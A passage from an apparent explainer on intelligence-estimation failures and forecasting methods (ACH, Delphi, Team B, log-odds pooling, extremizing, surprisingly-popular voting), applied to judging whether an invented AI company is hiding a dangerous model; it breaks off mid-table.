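American spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, did the most to correct the estimate. The Air Force still dissented in September 1961, claiming the Soviets had about 50 launchers. It operated the US bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so it stood to gain the most if the Soviet threat looked large. Its analysts may have sincerely believed their figure, but every time the agencies disagreed, the Air Force's number was the highest.

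British intelligence had much the same raw evidence as the Americans. Its estimates were more accurate for the intercontinental missiles but less accurate for medium-range missiles, so it wasn't simply better at interpreting evidence. The two countries' analysts had started from different assumptions.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine producer.

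In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1984, the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But Western governments badly underestimated the size and sophistication of the Soviet biological weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a program that had employed tens of thousands of people.

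Missing evidence was a bigger cause of error here than in the other cases. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but a building that grows bacteria for weapons may look just like one that grows them for vaccines. Outside experts couldn't easily settle the matter either. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered the Soviet account of the outbreak plausible in the 1980s, then led the research that disproved it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

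In 1981, the US government also accused the Soviet Union of supplying weapons that dropped fungal toxins on villages in Southeast Asia as "yellow rain". The accusation was probably false. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of yellow rain consisted largely of bee droppings. At the time, US officials were missing most of the Soviet Union's actual biological weapons work.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

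In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators found no stockpiles of either kind of weapon and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure. Almost all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon factories came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had fled to Germany and invented the story. German intelligence did not let American analysts question him but passed on his claims, which US officials turned into nearly 100 reports.

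The agencies cited a few other sources in support. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but its warning did not reach the people writing the October estimate. The commission also found that daily briefings for senior officials repeated information from a few sources, which made it seem to come from many.

Duplication also affected the satellite evidence. Analysts saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002 and concluded that production was rising. The commission found that they might have seen more activity only because the United States was taking more satellite pictures of those sites.

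All this rested on an assumption that Iraq must be hiding something. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s, so the suspicion was reasonable at first. But analysts then treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, so inspectors' failure to find weapons could hardly change their minds.

### Overcorrection and successes

A recent mistake can push the next estimate too far the other way. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program had been much more advanced than US intelligence had realized. Analysts in 2002 were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

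Estimates of Soviet forces alternated between too high and too low in a similar way. In the mid-1950s, US analysts expected too many Soviet bombers, an error that the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* links to a deceptive Soviet air display in 1955. They then expected too many missiles. By mid-1964, the agencies put the force at 205 to 235 launchers, according to a later estimate published by the State Department, so it reached the Army and Navy's figure for 1963 about a year late. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that estimates in the 1960s then tended to be too low. In the 1970s, the United States again seriously overestimated Soviet missiles, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Team A and Team B exercise, in which outsiders wrote a rival to the CIA's estimate, took place in the same decade.

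Always correcting estimates in the same direction would not have worked for long. A reviewer who knew only about the missile gap might lower every alarming estimate, and one who knew only about the Soviet bomb might raise every reassuring one.

These four cases can't show how often secret estimates are wrong, because people study such cases when something has gone badly. An accurate estimate rarely leads to an official inquiry. The September 1961 document that corrected the missile gap also put the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles at 250 to 300 launchers, a figure that had hardly changed since June and that new photographs supported. In 1964, the United States announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened. According to the CIA's history, the agency's near-term projections of Soviet forces were more accurate than those for several years ahead. To measure the failure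 rate, someone would have to choose a large set of old estimates without knowing how they turned out and then check them all.

Deciding how cautious an estimate should be also requires comparing the harm from missing a real threat with the harm from a false alarm. During the Second World War, Groves played down signs that Germany had no serious bomb program. Joshua Rovner, who reviewed Houghton's book, considers this understandable, because missing a German bomb would have been far worse than preparing for one that didn't exist. But he also warns that a false alarm can start a war, as in Iraq. Officials can consider these harms when they decide what to do, and ask analysts to leave them out of the probability.

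### How hidden AI models differ from hidden weapons

American companies hold many of the hidden facts about AI. US officials can ask these companies what their models can do, although a company may refuse, whereas the CIA of the late 1940s had no agents inside the Soviet Union. Missing evidence should therefore be a smaller problem in assessing American models than it was in assessing Soviet bombs, but it may be just as serious for foreign developers' models.

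Analysts also have less time to correct a mistake about AI. Under the 1961 estimate, the Soviets would need about 18 months to bring a missile complex into operation, even after speeding up. A satellite that missed a site in spring could still find it in autumn, before it was ready. If an AI company's internal models are two months ahead of its public ones, an agency that takes six months to revise an estimate will usually be describing an old model.

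Physical evidence is also harder to get for AI capabilities than for nuclear weapons. The Soviet bomb test scattered radioactive dust across the Pacific, and the United States had a working detection system by spring 1949. Natural events such as earthquakes had already set off 111 false alarms, but scientists could analyse the dust and identify a plutonium bomb. A model that breaks into a test computer inside a company leaves no such trace outside, so a wrong estimate may go uncorrected until someone announces, leaks or uses the capability.

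Gordin also compares forecasting the Soviet bomb with forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can). The Americans already knew how to build an atomic bomb and were watching a single rival, whereas AI forecasters must follow many developers and often don't agree on what they are forecasting. Even in the simpler case, people used "having the bomb" to mean anything from understanding the physics to owning a stockpile, so they could keep forecasting "five years" from 1945 to 1949 without admitting that the forecast had changed.

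### Signs of the same mistakes in an AI forecast

When evidence is missing, forecasts often become more precise even though the forecasters have learned nothing new. A reviewer should compare each forecast with the previous version. If the range of dates has narrowed, the forecasters should be able to name the new test or document that justified the change. If they report that a search for a hidden model found nothing, they should also estimate how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Another warning sign is that successive forecasts always put the capability "two years away".

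Evidence in another compartment is harder to spot, since the reviewer may not be cleared to see it either. One sign that a forecast has missed such evidence is that its authors can't name anyone they consulted outside their group. Suppose a team forecasts that a foreign developer is a year behind without consulting the officials who investigate thefts of model weights. It could make the same mistake as the analysts who didn't know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the US bomb project. The reviewer can ask those officials whether they would change the forecast, without asking why.

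To check for duplicated sources, a reviewer can trace each claim back to whoever first observed it. Three news stories, an analyst's note and an agency report about a secret model may all depend on one employee. Signs of this include identical wording, the same unusual number and dates that are close together. If secrecy rules hide the names, the agencies can give each original source a code that stays the same across reports. They should then send any warning that a source is unreliable to everyone who has used its code.

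Institutional interest may show up as a result just on the convenient side of a threshold, like Anthropic's estimate of a research speedup slightly below 2. It may also show up when the same office gives the highest or lowest number in every disagreement. This doesn't prove that the office is wrong. Gordin writes that the Air Force favored an early date for the Soviet bomb and the Navy a late one, each in line with its interests, and the early date was closer. But in 1960, the Air Force was the furthest from the truth. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence from someone who doesn't benefit from the answer, rather than just discount the interested party's estimate.

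The clearest sign of an unquestioned assumption is a growing list of explanations for evidence that doesn't fit. A modern version of the uranium argument would be that a foreign developer has too few advanced chips to have a dangerous model. If that developer releases a surprisingly good model, analysts might suggest that the test problems were in its training data. If it places an unusually large order for cooling equipment, they might say the data center is for something else. Each explanation could be correct, but after two or three, the reviewer should ask for a new estimate of the number of chips. Analysts could also write down in advance what evidence would make them abandon the assumption, which those who read the Bitterfeld reports never did.

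## Structured analytic techniques and how well they work

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for weighing evidence that are meant to reduce bias. A simple one is for analysts to write down in advance what would change their minds. US intelligence agencies have taught many of these techniques since the early 2000s. Researchers have tested one of them, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in several experiments. It leads analysts to look at more of the evidence and leave a fuller record, but it hasn't reliably made their conclusions more accurate.

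### Why US agencies adopted them

US intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Official reviews blamed both failures partly on how analysts reasoned. In 2004, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act required the agencies to use structured techniques, which had been optional for years.

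The techniques target well-known errors. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, lists four: looking mainly for evidence that supports a favored view (confirmation bias), staying too close to the first important fact (anchoring), assuming foreign leaders think as one's own would (mirror imaging), and preferring agreement to argument (groupthink). The agencies spent heavily on training but almost nothing on testing whether the techniques worked, because a technique designed to counter a known error seemed bound to help. When the RAND team interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, no agency was routinely measuring how the techniques affected its analysis.

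### The main procedures

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the beliefs on which a conclusion depends and examine each one. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper in which analysts did this for a widely shared judgment. The analysts identified four assumptions. For each, they set out the evidence for and against it, noted what they didn't know, asked whether it had once been right but no longer was, and worked out what would follow if it was wrong. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it.

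One assumption about Northfield, the invented AI company from the earlier sample questions, might be that it couldn't reach the cyber threshold without a much larger data center. If that is wrong, a lack of construction work is weak evidence that its models are below the threshold.

The psychologist Gary Klein objects that people can't easily list assumptions they don't know they are making. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018), he said that no data supported the practice of listing assumptions. His objection is fair but doesn't apply to every case. In 1947, a figure for Soviet uranium reserves misled analysts, but it was written in their own report, where a check could have caught it.

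In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to argue against the group's conclusion, whether or not that person disagrees with it. A red team is a separate group that challenges the conclusion or plays the adversary, for example by working out how Northfield would hide a model from inspectors. The red team should see the same files as the original group and report to the decision-maker, because the original group can easily ignore criticism that only it receives. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy didn't necessarily lead people to rethink their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their original view. This may be because a group can treat a routine objection as proof that it has considered the alternatives.

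An indicator list is a set of observable signs that analysts choose beforehand and check on a schedule. For Northfield, it could include new limits on which staff may join a project. Analysts should specify in the list how large a change would count, since otherwise they may dismiss each change as it appears. Indicators rely on precedent, so they can miss a development that happens in a new way.

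The analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is more elaborate. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised it and called it "surprisingly effective" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It has eight steps, which Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, set out roughly as follows:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, up to about seven.
2. List the evidence, including things that one would expect to see but hasn't.
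3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well they fit.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Provisionally favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how the result would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the rejected ones.
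8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

In the unusual fifth step, analysts don't count evidence in favor of a hypothesis, because Heuer thought people were too easily impressed by it.

### A matrix for Northfield

Suppose officials want to know whether Northfield has an undisclosed model above the cyber threshold. Its public models are all below it. The three hypotheses are that Northfield has no undisclosed model, that it has one below the threshold, and that it has one above. In the table, −2 means strongly inconsistent, −1 means inconsistent, and positive ratings mean consistent. Each percentage, also invented, is the chance of seeing that piece of evidence if the hypothesis were true.

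| Evidence | No model | Model below | Model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield leased a large data center nine months ago | −1 (50%) | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) |
| A browser maker credits Northfield with reporting 14 serious flaws in a month | −2 (2%) | −2 (5%) | +2 (50%) |
| The chief executive tells investors that no dangerous model is close | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) | −1 (60%) |
| No employee has leaked news of such a model | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) | −1 (75%) |
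| Northfield hasn't asked the government to review a model | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) | −1 (60%) |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−2** | **−3** |

ACH favors a model below the threshold, because that hypothesis has the least evidence against it. The other two are tied.

### The same case with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The flaw reports are 50% ÷ 5% = 10 times as probable if the model is above the threshold as they are if it is below. The data center is equally likely either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The last three pieces of evidence each weakly favor "below", with ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.5, which multiply to 2.7. All five pieces together therefore favor "above" over "below" by 10 ÷ 2.7, or about 3.7 to 1.

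Analysts also need a starting probability for each hypothesis, based on what they knew before seeing this evidence. Suppose they start with 40% for no model, 40% for a model below the threshold and 20% for one above it. They multiply each probability by the chances in its column, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For a model above the threshold, the product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.0216. The other two are 0.0029 for no model and 0.0117 for a model below the threshold. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 8% for no model, 32% for a model below the threshold and 60% for one above it.

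ACH gave a different answer because it gave three weak objections more weight than one very strong one. Each of the three facts that counted against a dangerous model would probably be true even if the model existed, since executives and most employees usually keep secrets. ACH never defines "inconsistent", so an analyst can reasonably call such facts inconsistent with the model. The matrix also has no place for the starting probabilities.

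A weakness of likelihood ratios is that someone has to estimate the probabilities behind them. If the flaw reports had a 20% chance under the "below" hypothesis instead of 5%, the probability of a model above the threshold would fall from 60% to 30%. Analysts who disagree about the result would at least know which estimate they disagree on.

The sixth step of ACH is useful with either method. Without the flaw reports, the probability of a dangerous model drops to 10%, so officials should check those reports first. They might learn that Northfield had hired a team of human experts to look for flaws.

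Both methods can give wrong answers when pieces of evidence share a source. Suppose Northfield's lawyers told the chief executive to reassure investors and also advised against asking for a review. The reassurance and the lack of a request then reflect one decision, and counting both would overstate the case that there is no dangerous model. If the lack of a request adds no information, leaving it out raises the probability of such a model from 60% to 69%.

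People using ACH may be especially prone to this mistake. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse, perhaps because people copied the same ratings into the next row. In the Iraq case, where many reports came from one engineer, a matrix with a row for each report would have looked very persuasive.

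### A test with 50 British analysts

The most informative experiment asked 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. A randomly chosen half received their half-day of ACH training before the task and were told to use the method. The others were trained afterwards and could work however they liked. Everyone received each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man (such as which languages he spoke), and how common each trait was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

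*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written work. The table gives its main results, along with the average error in the probabilities the same analysts gave for the four tribes.

| Measure | Used ACH | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy* | | |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in stated probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
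| *Consistency* | | |
| Scored all the evidence by the same rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| *Use and recording of evidence* | | |
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
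| Checked whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Both groups chose the correct tribe little more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The difference in average error could be due to chance, but if ACH had any effect on accuracy, it was probably small or harmful. Analysts using ACH were better at recognizing which facts were informative, but this didn't improve their conclusions. One likely reason is that so few of them used the population shares, which were the starting probabilities.

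The ACH group's stated probabilities were also less consistent with each other. The chances of belonging to the four tribes should add up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. That difference too could be due to chance. Rescaling everyone's numbers to add up to 100%, which takes a few seconds, cut the average error by about a third, more than the training did.

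Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the evidence against each tribe, as the fifth step requires, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. The experiment may therefore have tested a distorted version of ACH, but busy analysts are unlikely to follow the method more closely than these, who had just been trained and had the instructions in front of them. Counting both sides was also more sensible. Even the British Ministry of Defence's handbook departs from Heuer's method by having analysts score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

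The task was much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with clear evidence is unlikely to help with ambiguous evidence, which is plausible. But the instructions named all four tribes, so the task couldn't test whether the method helps people think of possibilities that others have missed. In the Iraq case, analysts might have gained most from taking seriously the idea that the weapons no longer existed.

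### Other tests

Karvetski and Mandel tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on less clear-cut evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases with verbal probabilities such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so instead of accuracy they measured whether people's judgments agreed with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage on any of their tests. When a source said there was a 50% chance that a claim was true, ACH users tended to count this in the claim's favor, although it supported neither side.

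They also report an experiment in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Averages of the earlier judgments were more accurate than averages of the later ones, and the gap grew as the researchers averaged more people's judgments. An organization that plans to combine many forecasts should therefore collect each person's probability before they use an ACH matrix, if it uses one at all.

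The evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, its main purpose, is mixed. According to Artner and colleagues, a 2004 experiment at the research organization Mitre found that ACH reduced the bias only in people without an intelligence background. The experiment had 24 participants, some of whom showed little bias to begin with. Karvetski and Mandel cite a more recent test, based on an intelligence scenario, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

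Otzipka and Volbert's 2026 experiment tested whether ACH reduces another bias, the tendency of expert witnesses to favor whoever hired them. They asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous accusation of child abuse on behalf of the defense, the accuser's lawyer or the court. Those working for the defense chose more evidence that cast doubt on the accusation than those working for the accuser's lawyer. ACH had no significant effect on this bias or on how credible participants found the accusation.

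This was a fairly demanding test of ACH, because German courts already expect these experts to consider other explanations, and the researchers reminded the control group to do so. It shows that the matrix adds little to that reminder, though the sample was too small to rule out a minor benefit.

The older studies that Artner and colleagues collected are no more encouraging. In a 2000 study of military analysts, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but made little difference in another. In two experiments by Philip Tetlock, writing out scenarios made predictions less accurate. The agencies, however, use scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures rather than to predict which will happen.

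Training in probability has a better record. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course on forecasting and common biases during the public tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The questions were very different from the tribe puzzle, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an organization with only a morning for training should probably use it to teach probability.

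Welton Chang also co-wrote a 2018 critique of structured techniques with Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock. They argue that a technique can overcorrect a bias. An overconfident analyst told to look for contrary evidence may become more accurate, but one who is already too cautious will become less so. They also argue that breaking a judgment into many small ratings adds a little random error at each step. The British experiment supports this objection, since only one of the 25 analysts using ACH scored all the evidence by the same rule.

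### Do the techniques expose reasoning to review?

Defenders of structured techniques can accept all this and still argue that accuracy isn't the only aim. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial questions partly because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered. If a reviewer can find and correct a mistake in the matrix, the organization may benefit even when filling it in didn't help the analyst.

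The British experiment appears to contradict this. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrix, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood how they decided. In the control group, the researchers could check only 16 of the 25 conclusions, all of which matched the analyst's working, whereas they could check everyone who used ACH. ACH seems to have produced more inconsistency and also made it easier to find.

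An audit trail is therefore useful if someone reads it before the conclusion goes out. A reviewer could have returned those nine assessments and asked for an explanation. An AI model on a closed network could probably compare a matrix with its conclusion, which is simple work, and could also rescore the evidence to look for inconsistencies. None of the experiments described here tested AI assistance, so it isn't clear how much it would improve the final answers.

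Artner and colleagues examined 63 intelligence reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. Only 18 showed signs of using a structured technique. Those tended to cover a wider range of outcomes, and the few that included an assumptions check stated their assumptions especially clearly. But most of the reports with alternative scenarios didn't explain where the scenarios came from.

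The reviewers judged quality by reading the papers and didn't check whether they turned out to be right. Better analysts may also be more willing to use the techniques. All 18 papers were mainly about how events might develop, and none used a technique to establish a present fact, such as whether a company has a particular model. The review therefore provides little evidence about the questions that matter most here.

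### Team A and Team B

A rival team can produce a worse answer than the one it was set up to challenge. In 1976, critics of the CIA thought its estimates of Soviet forces were too reassuring. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let outside experts examine the same secret evidence and write competing assessments. The CIA's analysts were Team A. Three outside panels took part, but "Team B" usually means the one on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

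The case for the exercise was reasonable. US estimates in the 1960s had tended to be too low, and Pipes thought the analysts were mirror imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. But the organizers filled the panel with people who already believed the Soviet threat was greater than the CIA said, a choice the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized.

Team B overestimated several Soviet weapons. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they had. It also suggested that they might have secretly deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, although it found no evidence that they had. A team told to find a threat can always find one if it treats missing evidence as a possible sign of secrecy. The same reasoning later misled analysts about Iraq.

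Team B's members had all the secret information they needed and were independent of the CIA, but they shared a bias of their own. An agency that wants a rival view of Northfield should choose people who disagree with one another, or set up one team to argue that the dangerous model exists and another to argue that it doesn't. Both teams should give probabilities for the same checkable claims.

The CIA still uses the format. Artner and colleagues describe a paper that presented two theories about a country's political future. Readers would have had trouble knowing what to do with it, because it left unclear whether the analysts really disagreed or were just doing an exercise, and it gave no indicators of which theory was proving right.

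### Delphi

Delphi is a way for people to exchange estimates without meeting. A coordinator sends everyone the same question, and each person privately returns a number and usually a reason. The coordinator then sends everyone the reasons, without names, and a summary of the numbers, such as the median and the range of the middle half. People revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The final median is the group's answer.

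Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for a secret military question. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 by the fifth. Nobody knows whether the final answers were more accurate, because people can converge by learning from one another or by just moving towards the middle.

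Delphi has done fairly well on other questions. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat the plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

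Because Delphi is anonymous, a junior analyst can disagree with a general without either of them knowing it. Delphi also suits compartmented work, because the coordinator can pass on the numbers without the reasons. But it can fail badly when only one person has the decisive evidence. Suppose five people in different compartments estimate the chance that Northfield has a model above the threshold, and they answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 85%. The fifth has seen a test result. The coordinator reports a median of 20% and a middle range of 15% to 25%, so the others don't learn that someone gave a much higher estimate. If the fifth person then moves halfway towards the median, to about 53%, and nobody else changes their estimate, the group's median is still 20%.

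The median estimate alone shouldn't settle the matter. Reporting the full range of estimates would alert the others, but it could also reveal that someone had seen something important. It is safer for the coordinator to privately ask anyone far from the median whether they are relying on direct evidence that the others may lack. If so, a person cleared for that compartment can examine the evidence and decide what to tell the group or the official who asked the question.

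### Techniques for divided secrets

People who share a compartment may be a poor choice to check one another's work. Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008), in *The CACHE study*, had students in groups of three analyse a case from separate locations, all using a shared version of ACH. Bias was weaker in groups whose members started with different views than in groups whose members started out agreeing. The study had only nine groups, but the result suggests that an agency should care more about who joins a team than about which technique the team uses.

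No experiment has compared all these techniques under real secrecy rules, so the suggestions below are based on how each procedure works and how it can fail.

| Compartment problem | Technique | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People may exchange numbers but can't meet or share documents | Delphi, with a private check on unusual answers | The median hides the one person who knows |
| One group has all the evidence but may have misread it | Table of hypotheses with likelihood ratios | The numbers look more certain than they are |
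| A conclusion depends on a figure from another compartment | Key assumptions check, sent to the people who own the figure | Nobody notices the assumption |
| A small cleared group always agrees | Red team from another office, with access to the same files | The organizers choose members for their opinions |
| One compartment knows what to look for and another is able to see it | Indicator list | The list reveals the secret |

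The last problem is common with AI models. An official who knows how a company behaves just before it reveals a powerful model could ask the analysts who watch data centers to look for the same signs elsewhere. The official can ask for the same monthly checks on every major developer to avoid revealing which company is under suspicion.

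## Combining judgments from people who may not share their evidence

If three people each think a claim is 43% likely, the right combined probability could be 43% or 87%, depending on whether they are relying on the same evidence. Secrecy rules may prevent the person combining their forecasts from finding out whether they are.

Suppose three analysts are estimating whether Northfield, the invented AI company, has a model above the cyber threshold. Each starts with a prior (a probability before seeing any secret evidence) of 20%. Each then reads a secret report that is three times as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

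The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each analyst multiplies these odds by the report's likelihood ratio of 3, which gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Converting back to a probability gives 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. All three analysts give this same answer, so their average is also 43%.

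Suppose three forecasters each start at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and each reads a report that triples the odds, so all three forecast 43%. If they read three separate reports, someone who saw all three would triple the odds three times, to 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a probability of 87%. If they all read the same report, it counts only once and 43% is right. In either case, choosing the wrong figure adds about 0.44² = 0.2 to the expected Brier score.

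The overlap can also be partial. Suppose each analyst's factor of 3 combines a ratio of 1.5 from a report they all read with a ratio of 2 from a private one. Each analyst still reports 43%, but the pooled odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 3, or 75%.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined answer should still be 2/3, but if they saw different flips of that coin, both landing heads, it should be 4/5. The person combining the forecasts receives two answers of 2/3 in either case, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can always be right.

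Even when people's evidence is separate, multiplying their ratios can give the wrong forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of forecasting tomorrow's flip of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Here too, one head justifies a forecast of 2/3. Two separate heads justify only 3/4, rather than the 4/5 that multiplying would give, because both flips are evidence about the coin and only indirectly about tomorrow. Similarly, two good test results may both show that a model is generally capable, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the chance that it passes a third test.

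### Formulas for combining forecasts

Someone combining forecasts can average their log-odds instead of their probabilities. The log-odds of a probability *p* are *L* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*L*)) converts the average back into a probability. This method gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. Forecasts of 20%, 20% and 97% have a plain average of 46%, while averaging the log-odds gives 56%. The method fails if anyone forecasts 0% or 100%, because that one forecast decides the result, so organizations should limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

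Neither average helps the three analysts, because averaging three identical forecasts gives the same forecast. Satopää and colleagues explain that averages tend to be too close to 50% even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a number *a* greater than 1.

Applied to the three analysts, however, the usual formula makes the answer worse. Their 43% is below 50%, so extremizing with *a* = 2 lowers it to 36%, although all three have found evidence that the model exists. The formula measures evidence from 50%, but these analysts started at 20%. If *L*₀ is the log-odds of the prior and *L̄* is the average log-odds of the forecasts, a better formula is

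*L*₀ + *a*(*L̄* − *L*₀)

With *a* = 1, this gives 43%, which is right if everyone saw the same report. With *a* = 3, the number of analysts, it gives 87%, which is right if the reports were separate. If the reports partly overlapped, *a* should be about 2.3. Anyone combining the forecasts therefore needs to ask for each person's prior as well as their forecast.

Organizations can estimate *a* from past questions, as the Good Judgment Project did with its weighted formula, but a value that suits one group may not suit another. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close teammates need little extremizing, while those from widely different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need almost none.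 An agency should therefore extremize very little within a compartment and more across compartments, though it may have too few settled questions to estimate either amount well.

### Asking people to predict one another's answers

Another approach is to ask people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

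Many people wrongly believe, for example, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know the mistake is common, so they predict many votes for Philadelphia. Harrisburg then gets more votes than the group predicted, so the method picks Harrisburg even if it loses the vote.

According to MIT, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It also made 22% to 24% fewer errors than two methods that considered people's confidence. Somebody already knew the answers to most of those questions, which is also true of many questions about undisclosed models.

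The combiner has to ask the three analysts about their evidence instead of their votes, because at 43% all three would vote "no" and expect the others to do the same. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes a version in which each person reports which of two signals they received and what share of the group they think received the same one.

Suppose each analyst's source raises an alarm 60% of the time if the model exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. An analyst with an alarm puts the chance that the model exists at 43%, and so expects 37% of colleagues with separate sources to have one too (0.43 × 60% + 0.57 × 20%). In fact all three analysts have alarms, far more than they predicted, so the method's answer is that the model exists. If they had knowingly read the same report, each would have predicted 100%. The result would have matched their predictions, and the method would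 have given no answer.

With so few people, the method is often wrong. If only one of three separate sources raises an alarm, the share is 33%, which exceeds the analysts' average prediction of 29%. The method's answer is therefore that the model exists, although the pooled evidence supports a probability of only 16%. When no such model exists, at least one of the three sources will raise a false alarm 49% of the time. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) notes that the guarantees behind this kind of method hold for very large groups. Analysts who don't know which other compartments exist also have little basis for predicting what people in them will say.

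Asa Palley and Jack Soll's pivoting method (2019) uses a similar question to adjust a number. In its simplest form, the combined forecast is

*m* + (*m* − *g*)

where *m* is the average forecast and *g* is the average guess about what the others will forecast. An analyst whose source raised no alarm would say 11%. An analyst with an alarm therefore expects a colleague with a separate source to say 0.37 × 43% + 0.63 × 11% = 23%, on average. Pivoting gives 43% + (43% − 23%) = 63%. If the analysts know that they all read the same report, they guess 43% for one another and pivoting leaves the forecast at 43%.

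| Method | Three separate reports | One shared report |
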